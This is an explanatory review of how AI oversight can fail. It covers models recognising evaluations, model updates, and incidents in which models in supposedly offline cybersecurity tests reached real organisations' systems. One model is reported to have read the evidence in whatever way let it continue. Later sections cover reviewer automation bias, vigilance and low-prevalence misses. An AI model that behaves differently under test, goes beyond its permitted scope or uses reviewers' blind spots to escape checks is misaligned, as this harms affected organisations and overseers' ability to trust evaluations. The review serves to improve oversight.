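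The models probably detect tests partly by writing style, since every model in one comparison found transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Questions that worked on one model could do little better than chance on another, so an auditor who asks the wrong ones may conclude that a model cannot recognise tests when it can. The study measured only what models can do when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether they then behave differently.

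Models that write out their reasoning sometimes remark that they may be in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation, report a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some newer figures are lower. *The Evaluation Differential* gives a rate of about 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's evaluations. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on hazardous robot tasks, found suspicion of being tested in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes in which the model continued to control the robot. Most of the episodes with suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

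These figures come from different models and tests, so they do not show a trend. They are also lower limits on how often models recognize a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few remarks about being tested in its own tests, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without writing it down.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In the robot tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39% of those where it did not. If suspicion caused the whole difference, the true rate in use would be 39%, but an auditor would measure 36% if the model was suspicious in one episode in five, and 27% if it was suspicious in four out of five. However, a more blatant hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, so suspicion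 may not be the cause. *SayDo* reports that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated test, then carried out the instruction anyway.

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give better evidence of cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* recounts that when Anthropic did this to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to voice awareness of a test, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use if it concludes that nothing it does in the test has consequences. So an auditor who knows that a model recognised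 the tests doesn't know how much to correct the result, or whether to correct it up or down.

Some evaluators have treated evaluation awareness as a reason to withhold judgement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Claude Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. More tests that the model can recognise would not settle the matter, because they would only narrow the bound on its behaviour when it can tell it is being tested.

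### After an update

An audit covers the version tested, and developers often replace that version. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) studies people who make decisions after seeing an AI system's recommendation. It shows that an update can make the system more accurate but make the person and the system together perform worse, because the new version makes mistakes where the user has learned to trust the old one.

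Suppose a system handles 90 of 100 kinds of case correctly, and its reviewer has learned which ten to check. An update fixes eight of the ten but introduces errors in four kinds the system used to get right. The system now handles 94 kinds correctly, but the reviewer still checks the same ten and misses the errors in those four. Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which here is 86 out of 90. Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates in the three tasks they studied, and they proposed penalising new errors during training. They studied small classifiers, but the argument does not depend on the kind of model.

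Auditing every new version helps only if the tests are sensitive enough to tell versions apart. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with and one without some early training tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and that it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

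A few hundred tests can miss an important difference between two versions of a system. If one version fails 6 of 300 tests and the other fails 12, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. But if those were the true failure rates, the second version would fail 2,000 more times than the first in a day of 100,000 actions.

### Wrong expectations about the test itself

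Evaluators also have expectations about their own set-up, and these can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes an example. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Anthropic assumed this was true. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online, and in a few runs models gained access to real organisations' systems.

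Neither company noticed for months. Anthropic began going through its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, so the mistaken belief about the set-up had lasted about six months. The July search had missed this incident because it covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and other runs turned out to have had access too.

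Checking a sample of transcripts would probably not have caught the incidents. The July search covered 141,006 runs and found six that belonged to the three incidents. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six, and Anthropic would have had to check around 55,000 for a 95% chance. The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, and these were not, because four of the six were runs of the same exercise. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic ran an automatic search of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found no other cases as serious as the four incidents.

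Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as its only layer of defence. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Evaluators must now verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and should confirm that the task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere. A monitor follows each run and ends it if the model goes outside the permitted scope. Instructions used to tell the model that it had no internet access. They should now tell it not to access the internet, so that the limit still applies if the evaluators are wrong about the network.

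The incidents also exposed a gap in Anthropic's testing. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. The company has since added such tests, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

### Looking for a flaw that is known to exist

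An audit that finds no flaws is easier to interpret if the auditor's methods have already found flaws that someone else knew were there. To test methods this way, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). The objective was to give whatever answers the programs used to grade it in training would score highly, including answers that exploited those programs' flaws. Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate the model.

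Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer can, and did not find it. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams and one model are very little evidence. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The experimenters had also put the flaw in the model themselves, so the trial did not measure how often the same methods would find one that arose by accident.

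Outside auditors often have less to work with than any of these teams. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment for METR, is based solely on the company's own report. Auditors who have only a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the tests, but they can't search transcripts for failures that the developer missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although according to the review, the company removed nothing and no conclusions changed. For its investigation of the four incidents, METR has much wider access, including to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks.

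Anthropic's investigation of the incidents shows how auditors can test competing explanations once they know that something went wrong. In July the company had attributed the models' behaviour to a belief that they were in a simulation, because they kept calling their environment one in their written reasoning. If that explanation was right, clearer signs that the environment was real should have made them stop. The investigators restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed fresh copies of the model single outputs from the run, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system.

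Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also said that its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong. The same method supported a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was real but assumed the target was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised this, the model went ahead much less often.

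A third model, an internal research model, had stopped without being told to once it identified the systems as real. In July the company cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. When the investigators reran that transcript, the model continued in most runs, so the one good outcome may have been luck.

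## How seeing the AI's answer changes the reviewer's own judgement

Researchers have tested how an AI's answer affects human reviewers by giving them cases with an answer attached and making some of the answers wrong. Anthropic's investigators used a similar method to learn what drove a model's behaviour, rerunning a transcript with one thing changed. Most of the experiments on human reviewers come from medicine. They show that the AI's answer affects where reviewers look, how they interpret what they find, and what they decide.

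### How the answer enters the judgement

Suppose a radiologist opens a mammogram on which software has outlined a faint spot. She looks at the spot first and gives the rest of the image less attention than she would have without the outline. The spot could be a tumour or overlapping tissue, and the outline makes her lean towards a tumour. Agreeing takes one click, but to disagree she must be sure enough to overrule the software and may have to explain why.

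The AI's answer can sway reviewers most in borderline cases. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians used reports to classify deposits in the neck arteries, with and without help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. With its help, junior physicians made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of their 800 readings were right without the model and wrong with it. In most of these, they confused neighbouring categories, typically where the report was ambiguous or the boundary unclear.

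Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists about working with a commercial detection tool. Two said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up anything the tool had marked, even if they doubted it. Another said that marked findings unsettle the referring physicians, so a radiologist who disagrees with the tool has to justify the disagreement to them.

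The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. A researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that both physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. However, the physicians whom Schlicker and colleagues tested on heart sounds did no better when they made their own judgement first.

### Omission and commission

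A reviewer can make an error of commission by following wrong advice, or an error of omission by missing a problem that the system did not flag. The distinction comes from aviation experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier in the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people working without it. Some also followed the aid's recommendations when their instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

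Errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses something the AI failed to flag, are harder to notice than errors of commission, because the reviewer never makes a decision about what they missed. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes an eye-tracking study of omissions by a group led by Adnan Taib at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme read 60 mammography examinations with and without AI prompts. The set included 14 cases with a false negative from the AI and 14 with a false positive, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Of the cancers the AI had missed, readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that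 readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time, which fits the idea that a prompt narrows the search.

Hospitals keep a human reader largely to catch cancers that the software misses, so losing almost half of those catches is serious. But the study had only ten readers, and its AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases, far more often than any tool in clinical use. AI can still improve screening overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. If radiologists overlooked cancers that the AI had missed, this would reduce such a gain but not necessarily cancel it.

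### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In the best-known experiment on commission errors, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The radiologists used BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious the findings are, which helps decide what happens to the patient next. Beside each image they saw a category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

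| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports how radiologists graded 12 mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded between two and three of the 12 correctly on average. Very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the field, graded between five and six correctly.

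The accuracy figures of 79.7% and 19.8% come from different mammograms, and the published comparison has no readings without a suggestion, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harm the suggestions did. Many accounts of this experiment nevertheless say that accuracy "fell", as if the same images had been read before and after. If the 12 mammograms were harder than the others, the radiologists would have made some of these mistakes without a suggestion. That is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points, and the inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high.

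The radiologists had some reason to rely on the system at first, because its first ten suggestions were correct. By the formula for learning from successes and failures, someone with no prior opinion of the system would then expect it to be right 11 times in 12, or 92% of the time. After those ten, it was right 70% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that nothing was at stake for patients and that the error rate was much higher than in practice, so it treats the result as evidence that radiologists are susceptible, but doesn't use the percentages as an estimate for routine screening.

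Unlike the mammography experiment, Kim and colleagues' study of aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) compared readings with and without the detection tool. The same nine radiologists read 20 scans both ways, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents with up to a year of neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists, and three neuroradiologists. Ten of the scans contained a false mark, usually on a harmless loop or widening of a vessel. The researchers first showed the readers five correct marks to build trust, and told them to look at the tool's marks before the original images.

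The three readers in each group rated ten places that the tool had falsely marked as aneurysms, giving 30 ratings per group. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of the 30 as certainly clear without the tool, but only 7 with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a difference that chance could explain, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19. The inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI for these places 9 times without the tool and 21 times with it.

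The tool also helped the inexperienced readers, who missed about 11 of 36 aneurysms without it and none with it. In signal detection theory, the marks gave them better evidence and made them more willing to flag things. Their catch rate and false-alarm rate therefore both rose, although the rise in false alarms over the whole set of scans was not statistically significant. A hospital might well accept a dozen unnecessary scans to find 11 more aneurysms.

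The finding that very experienced readers were immune to wrong AI suggestions needs more caution, since it rests on three people. The five most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were clearly not immune. Some of the difference may come from the tasks. A specialist can recognise that a marked vessel is a harmless loop, but the boundary between two BI-RADS categories depends partly on judgement, so there is less in the image to contradict a wrong suggestion.

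AI suggestions have a milder effect on people who have already committed to an answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents graded 223 breasts on their own, then graded them again four weeks later with a commercial AI tool's output and their own first answers in view. The residents changed 9.7% of their grades. They caught 82.3% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%. No group did a second reading without the AI, so some of these changes may have come from looking twice.

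### When the outcome contradicts the AI

The radiologists in these experiments did not find out whether they had been right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would stop following a wrong AI if they saw the result of every decision. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each participant decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive. After each decision, the physician immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

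The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each kind of patient, from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct answer as

P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without it),

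which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second. The numbers of recoveries below are what the average physician would have seen, given how often the group used the drug.

| | Share given the drug | Treated patients who recovered | All patients who recovered | Effectiveness, as rated | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 19 of 27 | 19 of 30 | 70 | 50 |
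| Experiment 1, "hardly sensitive" | 56% | 12 of 17 | 14 of 30 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 16 of 23 | 21 of 30 | 68 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "hardly sensitive" | 37% | 8 of 11 | 21 of 30 | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians made the AI look right by giving the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. Anyone who counted recoveries by label would have seen 19 in that group against 14 in the other and concluded that the labels worked. In the second experiment, the recovery totals were equal, but a physician who mainly remembered the patients who took the drug and recovered would still have counted twice as many with the favourable label.

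Physicians could tell whether the AI's labels meant anything only by comparing treated patients' recovery rates under each label. That comparison was rather noisy after one session, because with 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points. A physician who began with some confidence in the AI could reasonably have ended the first experiment still thinking the labels meant something. Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians, who knew nothing about the disease, may have been sensible to defer to the AI.

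Physicians seem to have thought a useless drug worked because they paid little attention to the untreated patients, a mistake people also make without any AI involved. In both experiments, they rated the drug at about 70 for "highly sensitive" patients, which is close to the share of treated patients who recovered. In the second experiment, untreated patients recovered just as often. Deference to the labels does not explain why the physicians thought the drug worked.

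In the first experiment, the researchers also asked the physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been. Physicians who rated it as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely when deciding whom to treat.

### Wrong advice from a machine or from a colleague

Language models complicate review further because they give reasons in fluent prose and the user can question them. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The suggestions contained no errors for one group, but for the other the researchers had inserted serious errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the suggestions, according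 to NEJM Clinician. The group with the errors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Only half of the cases contained errors, and not everyone looked at the suggestions, so the effect on those who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger than 14 points. But the comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its scores, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with any benefit from correct advice. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

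Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised the more basic objection that wrong information from any source makes people's decisions worse. A physician who reads a mistaken note from a consultant, for example, will also do worse than one who reads a correct note. On this view, the trial may show nothing specific to AI, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for what happened.

The missing control group would receive the same wrong suggestions, word for word, but believe they came from a human colleague. If that group did as badly as the AI group, the objection would be right, and if it did better, the difference would be the part of the harm due to AI. Another group, given no advice, would show how much harm the wrong suggestions do in total. The mammography experiment and *Doctors vs. Algorithms* also lack the human-source control. However, Vinas and her colleagues had earlier found the same pattern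 among members of the public, using labels that they did not describe as coming from an AI, which gives the objection some support.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

A much larger experiment found a difference, but only in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10. The student had answered five questions, and the teachers saw a list of which answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The others saw one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher was told, at random, that the mark came from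 either a colleague or an algorithm, and then gave their own mark.

| | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's suggestion | Average distance, algorithm's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully when they thought an algorithm had given it. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the uncorrected part was 22% larger, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the difference is 0.2 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, thinking an algorithm had given the mark made no detectable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

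Even teachers who saw a colleague's harsh mark ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark, whereas accepting the suggestion unchanged would have put them 3 points away. No teacher marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.4-point gap the suggestion caused. The extra effect of the AI label was small by comparison.

The researchers' explanation for the difference is questionable. They attribute more than half of it to teachers seeing the algorithm as more able, yet they also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying a mark they had already given.

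These experiments suggest that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are mostly right about the cause. People give weight to advice when they are uncertain, and labelling the advice as AI changes that weight only modestly, depending on the situation. The practical problem remains, because a hospital's AI advises on every case, while a colleague advises on only a few. But if the cause is ordinary advice-taking, teaching people specifically about AI may not reduce the problem much.

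### Rejecting good advice

People also override advice that is right. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to use algorithms that outperform people. The term comes from the title of a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both algorithm aversion and automation bias.

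The same group of people can rely on an AI both too much and too little. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but some did, particularly when its output appeared early and with little to help them interpret it. They also sometimes failed to adopt a correct suggestion.

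*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that some physicians dismissed correct advice that conflicted with their first impression. Others may have asked the model poor questions and so never seen a good answer. The trial did not test either explanation, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

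Reviewers may also override good advice as readily as bad. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals who made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination may be especially hard to catch case by case because it is a pattern across many applicants, and any single recommendation can look reasonable.

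### Which error a reviewer makes

Whether reviewers follow wrong advice or reject right advice depends partly on how well supported the advice looks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to medical questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also rated whether each source supported the model's answer, and they behaved very differently depending on whether at least one did.

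| | Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the model's answer | Physician right, model wrong: physician keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting source | 34% | 92% |
| At least one supporting source | 77% | 35% |

The physicians typically erred by rejecting good advice when they saw no support for it, and by accepting bad advice when they did. They decided for themselves what counted as support. Some may have seen it because they already found the answer convincing, so the figures do not prove that the sources changed their minds.

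Neither way of responding is better in general. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the model is right, counting only cases where either the physician or the model is right. The sceptical physicians in the first row end up with the right answer in a share

0.34*q* + 0.92(1 − *q*)

of these cases, and the more receptive ones in a share

0.77*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*).

The receptive physicians do better than the sceptical ones if the model is right in more than 57% of disagreements (*q* > 0.57), and worse if it is right in fewer.

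The same AI can be above that line for one reviewer and below it for another. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. If the reviewer alone is right 70% of the time, the AI is right and the reviewer wrong in 27% of cases, while the reviewer is right and the AI wrong in 7%. The AI is therefore right in 79% of their disagreements. With a specialist who is right 95% of the time, it is right in only 32%. Beginners should therefore defer more than specialists. The aneurysm study found that they did, but that they made the mistake of deferring just as readily on the marks that deserved a second look.

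A reviewer also has to know that the AI makes mistakes. Participants in the algorithm aversion experiments saw the model's errors, and many then avoided it. No one told the radiologists in the mammography experiment which suggestions were wrong. Some people notice poor performance anyway. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Their trust in it fell during the session, though nobody revealed the correct answers.

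Reviewers quickly notice that an AI is unreliable when it is right only 57% of the time, but tools in clinical use are wrong much less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read lung tissue slides with the help of an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or about one in 44. In 12 of those 120 readings, a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the wrong prediction. This rate of one in ten is much lower than in the mammography experiment, but the system's developers ran the trial themselves.

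## What long runs of correct output do to attention and skill

The AI system that the lung pathologists used was wrong in about one reading in 44. With a more reliable system, a reviewer may see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one, and may then let it through. This can happen in at least four ways, though people usually call it fatigue. Attention can lapse after a long watch. Reviewers who have learned that errors are rare may demand stronger evidence before they flag one. People with other work to do may stop looking at a system that has been running steadily. And people who no longer do a job themselves may, over months or years, lose the skill they need to judge it. A break helps a tired reviewer, but errors remain just as rare, so the reviewer may still demand stronger evidence before flagging one.

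### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In the experiments he published in 1948, people watched a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. According to the chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later studies found that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes.

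Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove it. Urging them to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, traces the dispute to two experiments from 1963. In one, people became less willing to report a signal as the watch went on (a stricter criterion). In the other, they became worse at telling signals from the background (lower sensitivity). A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found lower sensitivity in most of them. Some of that may be an artefact, because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall further. If their criterion becomes stricter, only the hits drop, and the calculation gives a lower sensitivity.

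People may also stop looking for short periods. Suppose a reviewer who catches 75% of errors and flags 5% of correct items starts passing every fifth item unread. Their catch rate falls to 60% and their false-alarm rate to 4%. Their measured sensitivity (d′) drops from 2.3 to 2.0 and their criterion looks slightly stricter, even though they judge the items they do read as well as before. When researchers applied a method that can separate lapses from lost sensitivity to a large set of data, lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

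Even the stricter criterion may have little to do with tiredness. The psychologist Angus Craig proposed that people start a watch expecting more signals than they will get, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. He found strong support for this in 30 published studies. His proposal also fits the finding that people who train on frequent signals keep doing better after the signals become rare.

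The signals in Mackworth's task appeared only briefly, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Most AI review is more like reading the X-ray. An approval prompt, for example, waits for an answer, so a reviewer whose attention drifts for ten seconds loses only those ten seconds, provided they read the prompt before they click. The half-hour limit is more relevant to a person watching an agent's live run scroll past.

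### Rare errors

People also miss rare things when they can look for as long as they like. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, as airport screeners search luggage for weapons. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper, reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other experiments have found the same pattern in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

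Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The second reading was a test with no patients waiting for results, which may also have made the radiologists more willing to flag cases. But the images were the same, so harder cases can't explain the difference.

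A perfectly rational reviewer would also miss more errors when errors are rare. Let *p* be the base rate. Before looking at an item, the reviewer puts the odds that it is wrong at *p*/(1 − *p*). The item then gives some evidence, which is *L* times as likely to come from a wrong item as from a correct one, so the odds become *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Flagging is worthwhile if these odds are higher than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The reviewer should therefore flag the item when *L* is greater than

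β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

With the two bell curves of signal detection theory and Φ for the share of a normal curve below a given point, this criterion gives

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′),

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − ln β / d′).

The table shows the results for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 items | False alarms per 1,000 items |
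|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 9 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 50 | 2 | 75% | 2.6 | 89 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the catch rate falls from 84% to about 10% as the base rate of errors drops from 50% to 1%, even though the reviewer is just as able as before and isn't tired. With the original criterion, the reviewer would have caught most of the ten errors in 1,000 items but raised nearly 160 false alarms. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at a 1% base rate catches about 75% of errors and raises 89 false alarms per 1,000 items.

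A falling catch rate is not necessarily bad, because the reviewer may still miss fewer errors in total as the system improves. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the reviewer misses 79 errors per 1,000 items on the worst system and only 9 on the best. A falling catch rate becomes a problem when misses do serious harm but the reviewer behaves as if they didn't. Reviewers can easily do this because colleagues complain about false alarms immediately, while a reviewer may never hear about a miss.

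The searchers in the 2005 experiment shifted their criterion less than the formula prescribes when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If they missed 7% of targets at a base rate of 50% with a neutral criterion, their sensitivity was about 3, and they should have missed 53% at a base rate of 1%. They missed only 30%, which would be right for someone who thinks a miss is six times as bad as a false alarm. The result therefore does not show that people neglect rare targets out of carelessness, although six is far too low a ratio when the target is a weapon or a tumour.

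A change of criterion is only part of the explanation. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes evidence that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner. In eye-tracking studies, radiologists had never looked directly at the area around the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed. Someone who stops early has less evidence to judge, so sensitivity also falls.

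The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how one group tried seven changes to the task, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Detection rose only when the researchers inserted bursts of frequent targets and told people after each answer whether it was right. People also raised more false alarms, as the formula predicts when people come to believe that targets are common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeded errors did no better than having two people read each mammogram.

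Adding harmless items to a reviewer's queue, for example by escalating more cases "to be on the safe side," lowers the base rate of errors. By the same formula, this gives the reviewer a good reason to flag fewer cases.

### Steady automation and competing work

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) kept the average number of failures the same and changed only how predictable the automation was. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. They had to notice and correct the faults it missed. The system handled the same share of faults throughout for one group, while for the other its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes.

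Participants whose automated system had constant reliability caught about a third of the faults the system missed, while those whose system varied in reliability caught about four fifths. Other participants, who only had to watch the automation, caught nearly all of its failures, even when its reliability was constant. The failures were therefore visible enough, and neither their rarity nor time on watch explains the difference between the groups. Participants with three tasks shifted their attention away from the one the automation seemed to be handling.

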